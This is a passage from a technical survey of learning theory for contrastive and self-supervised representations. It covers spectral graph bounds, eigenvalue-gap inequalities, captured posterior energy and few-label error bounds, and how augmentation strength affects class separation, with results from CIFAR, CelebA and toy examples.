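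HaoChen and colleagues relate their assumptions to conditional independence through a random walk that moves from a view to a random partner, then to a random partner of that one, and so on. Roughly, their condition is that the walk spreads through its own class long before it leaves. After a suitable number of steps, the start and end still have the same class but are otherwise nearly independent. Arora and colleagues had to assume this after a single step. In the two-bit example, the correlation with the start after $t$ steps is $0.64^t$ for the class and $0.81^t$ for the background, so the class correlation fades first.

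### Gaussian noise on separate manifolds

Nobody can calculate $\alpha$ or $\rho$ for most augmentations, but HaoChen and colleagues work out a simple case. The data lie in $m$ separate regions, such as curved surfaces, and the augmentation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. The edge between two views then has noticeable weight only if the views are close together.

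The connectivity of a region depends on its Cheeger constant $h$. For each way of cutting the region in two, the probability density summed over the cut is divided by the probability of the smaller side, and $h$ is the smallest of these ratios. It is large for a compact blob and small for a dumbbell, which has a narrow neck. For small $\sigma$, $\rho_{m+1}$ is at least a constant times $\sigma h$ for the region with the smallest $h$. Halving the noise can thus quadruple the bound $\alpha/\rho^2$ if $\alpha$ stays the same. More noise improves the connections within a region, but eventually it also mixes different regions and raises $\alpha$.

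They then calculate both quantities for a mixture of Gaussian groups. Each group has total variance 1 in a hidden space of $n'$ dimensions, and a smooth map turns hidden points into inputs with $n$ dimensions, stretching or shrinking distances by at most a factor $\kappa$. The group centres need to be only about $\kappa\sqrt{\log n/n'}$ apart. When $n'$ is large, this is far less than the typical hidden distance between two members of one group (about 1.4), so clustering by distance would fail.

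If the noise has a typical total length $s$ of at most order $1/\sqrt n$, then $\alpha$ is at most one over a polynomial in $n$, and $\rho$ is at least of order $s/(\kappa\sqrt n)$. This gives an error bound of $\tilde O(\kappa^2/(s^2\,\text{poly}(n)))$, which HaoChen and colleagues describe as small even for noise that is polynomially small in $n$. The example proves that weak augmentation can be enough at the population level. It is only indirect evidence about crops and colour changes, because their graphs may have a very different structure.

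### The central inequality

The core of the proof is short, and it is easiest to follow in terms of functions instead of matrices. The two-view operator $T$ (no longer the temperature) maps a function $g$ of one view to its expected value on the other:

$$(Tg)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(X_2)\mid X_1=x\right]$$

As a matrix, $T$ has entries $w_{xx'}/w_x$, the step probabilities of the random walk. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) points out that its eigenfunctions are the eigenvectors of $\bar A$ with each entry divided by $\sqrt{w_x}$. The eigenvalues are the same.

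Luthra and colleagues leave out the constant function and order the remaining eigenvalues as $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, so $\lambda_r=\gamma_{r+1}$. The eigenfunctions $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots$ are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. Each $\lambda_j$ is the correlation of $\psi_j$ across the two views, so its alignment loss is $2-2\lambda_j$. No $\lambda_j$ is negative, because the two views are independent given the original image.

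Take two equally common classes, $Y=\pm1$, and let $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ be the best prediction of the label from a view. Write it as $\eta=\sum_j\beta_j\psi_j$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta(X_1)-\eta(X_2))^2\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\eta^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\eta\,T\eta\right] = 2\sum_j(1-\lambda_j)\beta_j^2 \ge 2(1-\lambda_{r+1})\sum_{j>r}\beta_j^2$$

The last step drops the first $r$ terms, none of which is negative, and replaces each remaining factor $1-\lambda_j$ with the smallest of them. Dividing gives the eigenvalue-gap inequality:

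$$\sum_{j>r}\beta_j^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta(X_1)-\eta(X_2))^2\right]}{2(1-\lambda_{r+1})}$$

The left side is the part of the label signal that a representation made of the top $r$ eigenfunctions misses, and the part it keeps is the captured posterior energy. The numerator on the right is the alignment loss of the best label prediction, and the denominator is the alignment loss of the most stable feature that the representation omits. The bound is small when the label prediction changes much less between views than any omitted feature does. The encoder's own alignment loss doesn't appear in the bound.

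In the two-bit example, the best prediction is $0.8A$. It changes by 1.6 with probability 0.18, so the numerator is 0.461. With $r=1$, the representation is $B$ and the first omitted feature is $A$, which has an alignment loss of 0.72. The bound is $0.461/0.72=0.64$, exactly the signal that $B$ misses. With $r=2$, the first omitted feature is $AB$ and the bound is $0.461/0.963=0.48$, but the true value is 0 because the representation now contains $A$. The bound is loose here because the proof allows all the change in $\eta$ to come from omitted features, and in this case none of it does.

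The bound is loose because it assumes so little about the label. Johnson and colleagues prove that if we know only an upper limit on how much the target changes between views, the top eigenfunctions are the best features for the worst possible target. That target is a multiple of the first omitted eigenfunction, as $A$ is for $r=1$. A sharper bound would need information about the individual coefficients $\beta_j$.

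A small amount of missing signal also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because both sides of the inequality are 0 when the views contain no class content. The squared error of the best linear prediction is the class content lost in the views, $1-\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, plus the signal missed by the representation. The error rate is at most this sum, because a prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1.

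For $r=2$ in the example, the sum is $0.36+0.48=0.84$, which is worse than guessing, although the true error rate is 10%. If the augmentation flips the class bit with probability only 0.01, a single dimension is enough to encode the class. The bound is then 24%, while the true error rate is 1%.

Johnson and colleagues also show that the numerator is at most $2(1-\mathbb{E}[\eta^2])$. Since $1-\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$ is at most $4\alpha$, the error rate for two classes is at most

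$$\frac{4\alpha}{1-\lambda_{r+1}}+4\alpha$$

This is the explicit bound of HaoChen and colleagues with a slightly smaller second term, where $d=r+1$ because one dimension holds the constant function.

### Other losses and the number of labels

The inequality concerns a set of features, so it applies to any loss whose minimiser spans the top eigenfunctions. The alignment loss under whitening has this property. Luthra and colleagues prove that this still holds when a penalty on the covariance matrix replaces exact whitening, a change that only rescales the eigenfunctions.

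Johnson and colleagues show that if the similarity function is unrestricted, InfoNCE and the spectral loss both favour the ratio $w_{xx'}/(w_xw_{x'})$, which measures how much more often two views form a pair than they would by chance. (InfoNCE leaves a constant factor undetermined on each connected part of the graph.) But this ratio corresponds to the inner product itself in the spectral loss and to the exponential of the inner product in InfoNCE. A linear probe on an InfoNCE encoder is therefore not a linear function of the eigenfunctions, and Theorem 3.8 doesn't cover it. Johnson and colleagues need an extra step, kernel principal component analysis, to extract the eigenfunctions from the learned similarities.

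They tested this on a toy problem and on handwritten digits, using augmentations simple enough that they could calculate the true eigenfunctions. With sufficient tuning, several losses and network outputs recovered the eigenfunctions well. Recovery got worse when the outputs had fewer dimensions or a fixed length, and when the augmentation was weak. Weak augmentation leaves many eigenvalues close to 1, which makes the eigenfunctions hard to tell apart.

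The population bounds assume the best possible probe, while a real one has to learn from $n$ labelled views. Johnson and colleagues bound the resulting excess in average absolute error by

$$\frac{2dR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma_{d+1})}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the average squared change of the best predictor between views, and $R$ limits the size of the probe's weights and is large enough not to exclude the best ones. More dimensions reduce the second term but increase the first. For 2,048 dimensions and $R=1$, bringing the first term down to 0.1 would take 1.7 billion labels, far more than probes need in practice.

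Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, obtains a better dependence on the number of labels by spreading them along the graph. With $n$ labels, the error on the unlabelled images of a fixed sample is at most $C/n$ plus a term for links that cross class boundaries, which Oberman compares to the $\alpha$ of HaoChen and colleagues. If the graph has $q$ connected groups of similar size, $C$ is proportional to $q$, so the number of labels needed depends on the number of groups and not on the number of images.

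### Probe accuracy with the spectral loss

HaoChen and colleagues also trained networks with their loss and compared linear-probe accuracy with SimCLR and SimSiam:

| Dataset | Passes over the data | SimCLR | SimSiam | Spectral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 83.7% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 90.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 54.7% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 63.9% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
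| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 43.3% | 34.8% | 41.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 800 | 48.1% | 46.8% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 66.5% | 68.1% | 67.0% |

The spectral loss is clearly competitive, so the theory concerns a method that works. But the experiments depart from the theorem in two ways. The probe uses the output of the network's backbone, before the projection head, and the head's output is restricted to a sphere whose squared radius $\mu$ has to be tuned. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy after 800 passes was 40.8% with $\mu=1$, 49.9% with $\mu=3$ and 47.8% with $\mu=10$. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between methods, and the theorem doesn't predict them. On the three smaller datasets, the table gives the best result of the three settings, which slightly favours the spectral loss. HaoChen and colleagues didn't measure $\alpha$ or $\rho$ for these datasets, so the accuracies are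 stronger evidence for the loss than for the bound.

### When the bound becomes 0/0

Zhang and colleagues object that the theorem covers only the spectral loss, and that $\alpha/\rho^2$ becomes 0/0 in cases where their own theory still applies. They also give a version of their bound that replaces the path length $D$ with an expression in the two largest eigenvalues of each class's graph. If all $N$ images of a class have the same number of links, this expression is $\log(N-1)$ divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two eigenvalues. For a billion images and a ratio of 2, it is about 30. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ this adds 3 to the bound on the loss, far more than the difference between the loss from guessing and the ideal loss. The bound of HaoChen and colleagues does not depend on the size of the graph in this way.

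One 0/0 case arises when each of the $K$ classes is connected and no pair crosses between classes, but the representation has $d \le 2K$ dimensions. Then $\alpha$ is 0, and so is $\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$, because the classes provide a division that no pair crosses. For $d$ between $K$ and $2K$, the 0/0 comes only from using conductance. The explicit version with eigenvalues still applies, and since $\gamma_{d+1}$ is below 1, it guarantees an error of 0. For $d<K$, the theorem gives no guarantee, and a guarantee of zero error would be false. With ten classes and five dimensions, for example, an encoder can minimise the spectral loss by giving five classes a coordinate each and mapping the other five to the origin, where no probe can distinguish them.

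In the other case, the setting of Proposition 6, no two images share a view. Each image is then a separate part of the graph, and the eigenvalue 1 occurs once for each image. Any whitened encoder that maps all views of an image to one point reaches the minimum loss of $-d$, even if it places the images without regard to class. Some minimisers therefore have chance accuracy, and no useful bound can hold for all of them. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues don't give a useful guarantee here either.

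## Which labels survive alignment and which are lost?

The graph bound depends on the label only through how much the best prediction of it changes between views, so it can give the same guarantee for labels that probes predict with very different accuracy. In music, for example, pitch shifting changes a recording's key and time stretching changes its tempo. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) reports that standard contrastive training with these augmentations hurt later estimation of key and tempo but helped automatic tagging, which depends less on either. The probes were small nonlinear networks, so the restriction to linear classifiers doesn't explain the worse results on key and tempo.

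Luthra and colleagues measure how well a representation preserves a given label, and derive what this implies for the shape of the classes and for learning from few labeled examples.

### How much of a label remains

Let $Y=\pm1$ again be a label with two equally common classes. Its best prediction from a view, $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, is called the posterior score. A score of 0.8 means that the view belongs to class $+1$ with probability 90%. For a representation $F$ with $r$ coordinates of mean 0, let $\Pi_F\eta$ be the linear combination of those coordinates that comes closest to $\eta$ in mean square. The captured posterior energy is the mean square of this combination:

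$$B(F)=\mathbb{E}\left[(\Pi_F\eta)(X)^2\right]$$

$B(F)$ lies between 0 and 1. Here $B$ no longer stands for the style bit. The remainder, $1-B(F)$, is the squared error of the best linear prediction of $Y$, and it combines the class content lost in the views with that lost in the representation.

Invertible linear maps of the representation don't change $B(F)$. If the representation is whitened, the formula simplifies to $B(F)=\|\mathbb{E}[Y F(X)]\|^2$.

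So far, $F$ can be any representation. At the population optimum of alignment under whitening, it spans the $r$ most stable eigenfunctions $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_r$ of the two-view operator, and therefore

$$B_r=\sum_{j=1}^r\beta_j^2,\qquad \beta_j=\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)]$$

The augmentation and the images determine the functions $\psi_j$, and the label determines only the overlaps $\beta_j$. A label survives alignment to the extent that the stable functions make up its posterior score.

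Luthra and colleagues show that a simplified version of methods like SimSiam, which predict one view's output from the other's, leads to the same functions. With a whitened representation and the best linear predictor, the smallest prediction error is $r-\sum_{j\le r}\lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ is the correlation of $\psi_j$ across views. The simplified version leaves out the stop-gradient, so it describes the goal of these methods better than their training. According to Oberman, it is now a standard view that the various self-supervised losses recover the same kind of leading functions.

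### Why classes can stay wide

Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the two class means of a whitened representation. The classes are equally common and the overall mean is 0, so $\mu_-=-\mu_+$ and $\mu_+=\mathbb{E}[YF(X)]$. Each mean therefore has squared length $B$, and the squared distance between them is $4B$.

Whitening fixes the total variance at 1 in every direction, including along the line joining the means. The means sit at $\pm\sqrt B$ on this line and account for $B$ of that variance, which leaves an average of $1-B$ within the classes. The directional variance ratio adds the variances of the two classes along the line and divides by the squared distance between the means:

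$$\tilde V=\frac{2(1-B)}{4B}=\frac{1-B}{2B}$$

If we count the spread in all $r$ directions instead, the same calculation gives $V=(r-B)/(2B)$. For $B=0.9$ and $r=64$, the directional ratio is 0.056 and the full ratio is 35. Even at $B=1$, where the classes are perfectly separated, the full ratio is 31.5.

The classes then resemble two parallel sheets, thin along the line between their means and wide in the other 63 directions. A linear probe that uses only the position along this line is unaffected by the width. Supervised training often shrinks each class almost to a point, which researchers call neural collapse. A whitened representation with more than one dimension can't shrink two classes this way, because whitening requires variance in every direction and two points vary only along the line between them.

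The formula also shows why the least-squares probe follows the line between the means. For a probe with weights $w$ and intercept $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-w^\top F(X)-b)^2\right]=1-2w^\top\mu_++\|w\|^2+b^2$$

The minimum is at $w=\mu_+$ and $b=0$. The weights are half the difference between the class means, and their squared length is $B$. A nearest-centroid classifier that uses the true means makes the same predictions as this probe. A probe trained with a different loss may make fewer errors.

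These identities require whitened features. When a covariance penalty replaces the whitening constraint, as in VICReg, more stable functions have a larger scale at the optimum, and $B$ alone no longer determines the directional ratio. Whitening the features after training restores the identities without changing what a linear probe can predict.

### Learning from a few labels

In practice, a classifier has to estimate the class means from $m$ labelled examples per class. For a whitened representation, Luthra and colleagues prove that the expected error of the nearest-centroid classifier is at most

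$$1-B+\frac{r-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}$$

The term $1-B$ remains even when the true means are known. It comes from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a variable with a given mean and variance can fall below a threshold. The middle term is the sampling error in the estimated means, which adds up over all $r$ dimensions. The last term bounds the probability that the estimated line points the wrong way, and it is usually tiny.

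For $B=0.9$ and $r=64$, the bound is about 0.73 with 100 labels per class, which is uninformative because guessing has an error of 0.5. The bound first drops below 0.5 at 158 labels per class and is about 0.16 at 1,000. Adding dimensions to the representation can raise $B$ but also raises $r/m$, so the bound tends to be lower with fewer dimensions when labels are scarce.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) bounds the error for any number of classes without assuming whitening. Its ratio $\tilde V_{ij}$ uses only the spread of class $i$ along the line to class $j$. If the true class means are used, an image of class $i$ is closer to the mean of class $j$ than to its own with probability at most $q/(1+q)$, where $q = 4\tilde V_{ij}$.

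Four is also provably the smallest factor possible in a bound based on the variance alone. For a whitened representation with two equally spread classes, $q/(1+q)$ equals $1-B$, so the two papers' results give the same remaining error when labels are plentiful.

The bounds differ greatly in how much error they attribute to estimating the means. In the example with 1,000 labels per class, the bound of Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti is about 6 unless the features have very heavy tails. An earlier bound by Luthra, Yang and Galanti, who introduced the directional ratio, is about 11. Both contain terms that grow with the full ratio of 35, whereas whitening limits the effect of the spread to $(r-B)/m$.

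The multiclass bound adds up the errors towards every wrong class. When Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti trained four kinds of encoder on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, the directional ratio fell from 0.5–2 to about 1/32–1/8. If the ratio is 1/32 for every pair, the bound's leading term is 0.125 for two classes but 1.1 for ten, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Their few-label tests used two classes at a time, and in those tests the bound was informative with a moderate number of labels.

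The training results also show that classes can be thin and wide without exact whitening. In SimCLR, VICReg, DINOv2 and MAE (which reconstructs hidden parts of an image), the spread along the lines between class means shrank far more than the total spread, which fell modestly and sometimes rose for a while.

### Forty labels for the same faces

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the person is smiling, so researchers can compare 40 labels on a single representation. Luthra and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 encoders on CelebA, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, which whitens its outputs during training. They also used three encoders that other groups had trained on ImageNet: VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image.

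For each encoder, they used unlabelled pairs of views to find the $r$ most stable directions among its features, then whitened them. For every attribute, they discarded images until the two classes were equally common, then measured $B$ on the remaining unaltered photographs.

$B$ varied widely across the 40 attributes. A few came near 1 with a moderate number of dimensions, but the average stayed lower. Trained encoders captured more than randomly initialised ones over most of the range of $r$.

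To test the formula for the directional ratio, Luthra and colleagues calculated $(1-B)/(2B)$ from one half of the training images and measured the ratio on the other half. Predicted and observed values agreed closely for all encoders, over more than two orders of magnitude. Because the formula is an algebraic identity for any whitened representation, including one from an untrained network, this agreement shows that the estimates carry over to new images and that whitening holds well enough. It is not evidence that self-supervised training preserves useful labels.

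A more direct test of that question kept only the directions whose stability across views was at least a thousandth of the highest for each encoder, and compared their $B$ with the $B$ of all the features. For the ImageNet encoders, the median absolute difference across attributes was below 0.05, although the test removed most directions from VICReg, leaving 763 of 2,048, and from I-JEPA, leaving 263 of 1,280. I-JEPA didn't train on augmented pairs, so the pairs are only a stand-in in its case. For the encoders trained on CelebA, the retained directions covered nearly the whole feature space, so the two values were expected to agree.

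Discarding unstable features therefore reduces linear-probe accuracy on these labels only slightly. But the stable directions came from the encoder's own features, so the test can't show that the encoder learned the most stable functions of the whole image distribution, as the population optimum would.

The few-label bound held in every configuration tested, and the measured error fell as $B$ rose. The bounds for distinguishing the classes "male" and "female" with the W-MSE encoder were:

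| Labels per class | Luthra, Yang and Galanti | Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti | Luthra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138.1 | 1,544.4 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 282.5 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 126.7 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 6.70 | 10.27 | 0.190 |
| 500 | 3.53 | 2.05 | 0.161 |

The comparison somewhat favours the last column because it uses whitened features and the best $r$ for each row, while the other two columns use all features without whitening. Calculating $B$ also takes many labels, so the bound is more useful for explaining why a few labels are enough than for someone who has only a few.

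With one label per class ($m=1$), the bound is at least 1 for two or more dimensions, so the value of 0.490 must come from $r=1$. Solving for $B$ gives about 0.81, which also reproduces the bounds for 5 and 10 labels. The encoder's most stable feature, a single number, therefore captured about 81% of this label's variance.

The theory behind these tests covers only two equally common classes. Many real labels are rare or have many values, and Luthra and colleagues leave the multiclass case open.

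### Room for several labels

A representation can serve many labels at once because each needs only one direction. But if the labels are balanced and uncorrelated with each other, their captured energies across $r$ whitened coordinates add up to at most $r$, because each coordinate's squared correlations with the labels sum to at most 1.

A set of $2^{20}$ equally likely images (about a million) can be given $2^{20}-1$ balanced two-class labels that are mutually uncorrelated. An encoder with 2,048 dimensions captures at most 0.2% of their energy on average. Almost every way of dividing the images into two groups is therefore lost, and the choice of positive pairs influences which few survive.

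Labels that survive tend to lie along perpendicular directions. If two uncorrelated labels can be read perfectly from any view and each has $B=0.9$, a theorem of Luthra and colleagues limits the cosine between their class lines to 0.11 in absolute value. If the lines pointed in similar directions, the difference between one label's classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, would also appear as spread within the other label's classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti prove a similar result without whitening, for independent labels with small directional ratios.

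When three labels are well captured, the mean representations of their eight combinations lie near the corners of a box with sides of length $2\sqrt B$. Luthra and colleagues tested 1,646 sets of three CelebA attributes for each encoder. Sets with higher average $B$ fitted the predicted box better, and their class lines overlapped less. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti trained encoders on artificial images in which colour, background, shape and size varied independently. The class lines for different properties overlapped substantially at first, but the median cosine between them fell close to 0 during training.

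### Labels nobody knows in advance

Computing the overlaps $\beta_j$ requires labels, which a developer may not have when training the encoder. The worst-case result of Johnson and colleagues needs only a limit on how much the target changes between views. The targets within this limit fill an ellipsoid whose longest axes lie along the most stable functions. An $r$-dimensional representation that includes the $r$ longest axes minimizes the largest part of any target that it misses. It also makes the least stable prediction available to a probe as stable as possible, so the probe has less room to fit details of individual views.

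*Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any variable that training associates with an input, such as an augmented copy, a nearby data point or a human label. It calls this variable a context. Its operator maps a function of the context to the function's expected value given the input, and a representation "learns the contexture" if it spans the operator's top $d$ singular functions, excluding the constant. When the context is an augmented copy, the squared singular values $s_j^2$ are the earlier correlations $\lambda_j$, and the singular functions on the original images are, up to scale, averages of the $\psi_j$ over each image's views.

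Their framework also describes what supervised training loses. If the context is a class label that the image fully determines, only functions of the class have positive singular values. A representation containing only these functions can distinguish dogs from lorries, but it can't capture differences within a class, such as light and dark fur.

To compare labels, Zhai and colleagues define compatibility, whose square is the average of $s_j^2$ weighted by the label's squared overlap with each singular function. Call this square $c$. For every $d$-dimensional encoder, some label with the given compatibility loses at least the fraction

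$$\frac{s_1^2-c}{s_1^2-s_{d+1}^2}$$

of its variance. With $s_1^2=0.95$ and $s_{d+1}^2=0.5$, this is 11% for $c=0.9$ and 78% for $c=0.6$. When $c$ is at least the average of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, an encoder that learns the contexture achieves the limit for all labels that are at least this compatible. An encoder designed for one known label could of course do better on that label.

But a label with low compatibility can still survive alignment, and alignment can affect two labels differently even if they are equally stable on average. Suppose a view contains three independent features, each $+1$ or $-1$, with correlations across views of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. One label's posterior score is $\sqrt{0.5}$ times the second feature. Another's is half the sum of the first and third. Both scores have a mean square of 0.5, and their mean squared change between views is also 0.5.

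A one-dimensional representation keeps only the most stable feature, which captures none of the first label's signal and half of the second's. A two-dimensional representation captures all of the first label's signal but still only half of the second's. We need the individual overlaps to tell these cases apart, and we can't compute those without the labels.

Zhai and colleagues measured such overlaps on two datasets. For measurements of abalone, a shellfish, with nearby data points as the context, the top five functions captured most of the target's variance. For handwritten digits with random crops, the label was whether the digit exceeds 4, and its cosine with the estimated 150th function was still close to 0.1. Adding dimensions steadily reduced the probe's error on the digits, but on the abalone data it captured little more of the target and made the probe harder to fit from limited data.

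## How strong can augmentation be before it removes the class?

A small crop of a dog photograph may show only fur, which helps link the photograph to those of other dogs, or only grass, which could equally come from a photograph of a cow. The theories above treat this loss of class content differently, and some hold only when there is none.

### What the theories require of the views

The table applies each theory to the two-bit example, but with a class bit that flips in only 1% of views and a background bit that still flips in 5%. The best guess of the class from one view is then wrong 1% of the time.

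| Theory | Requirement | How the guarantee worsens | Result for 1% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No view can come from images of two classes | It allows no loss | The theorem doesn't apply |
| HaoChen and colleagues | Some classifier guesses the class from a view with error at most $\alpha$ | The error bound is proportional to $\alpha$ and grows as the eigenvalue gap shrinks | Error at most 29% |
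| Zhang and colleagues | The two views of a pair have different labels with probability at most $\alpha$ | The loss bound rises by $4\sqrt\alpha$ | Adds 0.56 to the loss |
| Luthra and colleagues | None, but the label signal has to lie in the view-stable functions for $B$ to be high | The error bound rises by as much as $B$ falls | Error at most 4% |

Because of the square root, the guarantee is useful only if label consistency, the condition of Zhang and colleagues, holds very closely. With two classes, the rescaled loss is 0 for guessing and about −0.57 for an ideal encoder, so if 1% of views flip the label, the bound guarantees almost no improvement over guessing. To make the square-root term ten times smaller, $\alpha$ has to be a hundred times smaller.

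Label consistency also depends on what counts as a view's label. The table labels each view by the class bit it shows. If each view takes the label of its original image, two views of one image always have the same label, and $\alpha$ is 0 even for an augmentation that turns every picture blank. The bound still holds for blank views but guarantees nothing, because the contrastive loss can't fall below its value for guessing.

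Huang and colleagues' condition is the strictest, since a single grass crop shared by a photo of a dog and a photo of a cow violates it. However, their argument for Theorem 1, outlined earlier, doesn't seem to need it. If well-aligned images of two classes shared views, the class centres would usually be too close together to meet the theorem's condition on them anyway.

Luthra and colleagues get the tightest result because they use labels to measure the label's signal instead of assuming a worst case. The part of their error term $1-B$ that comes from the views is $1-\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$. For two equally common classes and a best-guess error of $\alpha$, it lies between $2\alpha$ and $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$. In the two-bit example, $\alpha$ is 1% and about 4% of the signal is lost, which is the upper end of this range. If 2% of the views were blank and the others showed the class perfectly, $\alpha$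 would still be 1%, but only 2% of the signal would be lost.

### From isolated images to merged classes

Zhang and colleagues analyse augmentation strength in a simple model. Each class consists of $N$ images scattered evenly around a centre $c_k$ on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the augmentation adds a random number between 0 and $r$ to every coordinate. Their Theorem 14 divides the possible strengths $r$ into four ranges:

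- Below $r_1$, no two images share a view, so an encoder can scatter the images at random as in Proposition 6.
- Between $r_1$ and $r_2$, some images of a class share views.
- Between $r_2$ and $r_3$, every two images of a class share a view, and images of different classes never do.
- From $r_3$ on, different classes can share views, and label consistency can fail.

Apart from a correction factor close to 1, the thresholds are

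$$r_1 = \frac{[(d/2)!]^{1/d}}{\sqrt\pi}\left(\tfrac1d\right)!\left(\frac{S}{N-1}\right)^{1/d},\qquad r_2 = \frac{[(d/2)!]^{1/d}}{\sqrt\pi}\,\frac{(N-2+\frac1d)!}{(N-2)!}\left(\frac{S}{N-1}\right)^{1/d},\qquad r_3=\tfrac12\min_{i\ne j}\|c_i-c_j\|$$

where $S$ is the surface area over which a class spreads. With more images, $r_1$ shrinks because neighbours get closer, while $r_2$ stays near the width of the class.

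Theorem 10, which bounds the loss using paths between images, needs each class to be connected but doesn't need every two images to share a view. Theorem 14 states that this holds everywhere between $r_1$ and $r_3$, which is too generous, because just above $r_1$ there may be only a single linked pair. Theorem 15 therefore gives a separate threshold for connectivity in two or more dimensions, where $V_u$ is the volume of the unit ball:

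$$r_{mc} = O\left(\left(\frac{2(1-1/d)\,S\log N}{V_u N^2}\right)^{1/d}\right)$$

The square on $N$ appears to be a mistake. An image has on average about $NV_ur^d/S$ neighbours within distance $r$. At the strength in the formula, this average is roughly $2\log N/N$, so nearly every image would be isolated, and the threshold would fall below $r_1$. With $N$ in place of $N^2$, the average is about $2\log N$, which is the usual condition for a random graph of this kind to be connected.

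A class with more images needs less augmentation, but the reduction is tiny in high dimensions. For a million images, the factor $N^{-1/d}$ is 0.001 in two dimensions, 0.25 in ten and 0.99 in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real images need strong augmentation. They add that Gaussian noise strong enough to link images would also change their labels, which would explain why practitioners prefer crops and colour changes.

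The need for stronger augmentation can disappear at the population level. In the Gaussian-noise example of HaoChen and colleagues, suppose a flat gap of width $\Delta$ separates two classes. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ carries a view past the middle of the gap with probability at most 0.6% for $\sigma=\Delta/5$ and 0.00003% for $\sigma=\Delta/10$. Halving the noise can quadruple $1/\rho^2$, but here it divides the limit on $\alpha$ by more than 20,000, so the bound $\alpha/\rho^2$ keeps improving as the noise gets weaker. This works because the full distribution, unlike a finite set of $N$ images, contains images arbitrarily close together, which even tiny noise can link.

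Zhang and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data, with two classes around opposite poles of a sphere in three dimensions. As the noise $r$ increased, accuracy rose and then fell to 50%. It was highest at $r=0.5$, where each class was connected, with a longest path of $D=2$, and no links joined the two classes.

Accuracy in their CIFAR-10 cropping test, described earlier, followed the same pattern and was highest for medium crops. With the extreme crops, which covered only 10 to 31 of an image's 1,024 pixels, 87.6% of links joined different classes. About 90% of random links between ten equal classes would do so, so these links were almost unrelated to class. However, a trained network judged the similarity, so some links may join images that share no view but differ in details the network ignores.

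Accuracy can also rise and fall without any change in which images share views. In the two-bit example, every image can produce every view. If the augmentation flips the background bit with probability $t$ and the class bit with probability $0.05+t/5$, a larger $t$ means stronger augmentation. While $t$ is below 0.0625, the background bit flips less often than the class bit, so the best one-number representation keeps the background bit and accuracy is 50%. Above 0.0625, the representation keeps the class bit and accuracy jumps to about 94%. Accuracy then falls slowly to 85% at $t=0.5$ as the views lose class content.

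The best strength depends on the label. When Luthra and colleagues trained encoders on faces, they raised the minimum crop size from 8% of the image, the usual setting for ImageNet, to 20% to keep more of the face. They also changed hue less and converted fewer images to greyscale. But they didn't compare these settings with the standard ones, so their results don't show how many attributes the changes preserved.

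### Removing and weakening augmentations

Huang and colleagues started with five augmentations and removed them one at a time, training a new ResNet-18 encoder after each removal:

| Remaining augmentations | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | Barlow Twins, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, blur, greyscale, colour distortion, flips | 89.76% | 57.74% | 86.91% |
| Crops, blur, greyscale, colour distortion | 88.48% | 55.43% | 85.38% |
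| Crops, blur, greyscale | 83.50% | 45.10% | 82.00% |
| Crops, blur | 63.23% | 28.01% | 67.83% |
| Crops | 62.74% | 27.95% | 67.77% |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from removing the two colour augmentations, and removing the second lowers accuracy far more than removing the first. Random greyscale apparently provides much of the benefit of colour distortion when it is the only colour augmentation left.

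Huang and colleagues measured these accuracies with nearest-neighbour evaluation, not a linear probe. This method gives an image the most common class among the labelled images closest to it. If a class forms several separate clusters, the method can still classify its images accurately when the nearest-centroid classifier in their theorem does badly.

They also varied the strength of colour distortion, with crops as the only other augmentation. SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.75% at full strength to 74.23% at one eighth. They didn't test beyond full strength, so the experiment doesn't show where more distortion starts to lower accuracy.

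The concentration measure couldn't have predicted the point at which augmentation removes the class, because adding augmentations can only improve the measure. The harm from merging classes enters the theory only through the assumption that classes share no views.

Huang and colleagues also tested all ten pairs of augmentations. They estimated $1-\sigma$, the fraction of images outside the main part of their class, and found that it closely tracked the error rate. Cropping with colour distortion gave the lowest value for both. This supports their explanation that colour changes bring differently coloured dogs closer together. But colour changes also make colour less consistent across views, so an encoder is less likely to use it as a shortcut. Both effects should improve accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

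### A bound that trades two distances

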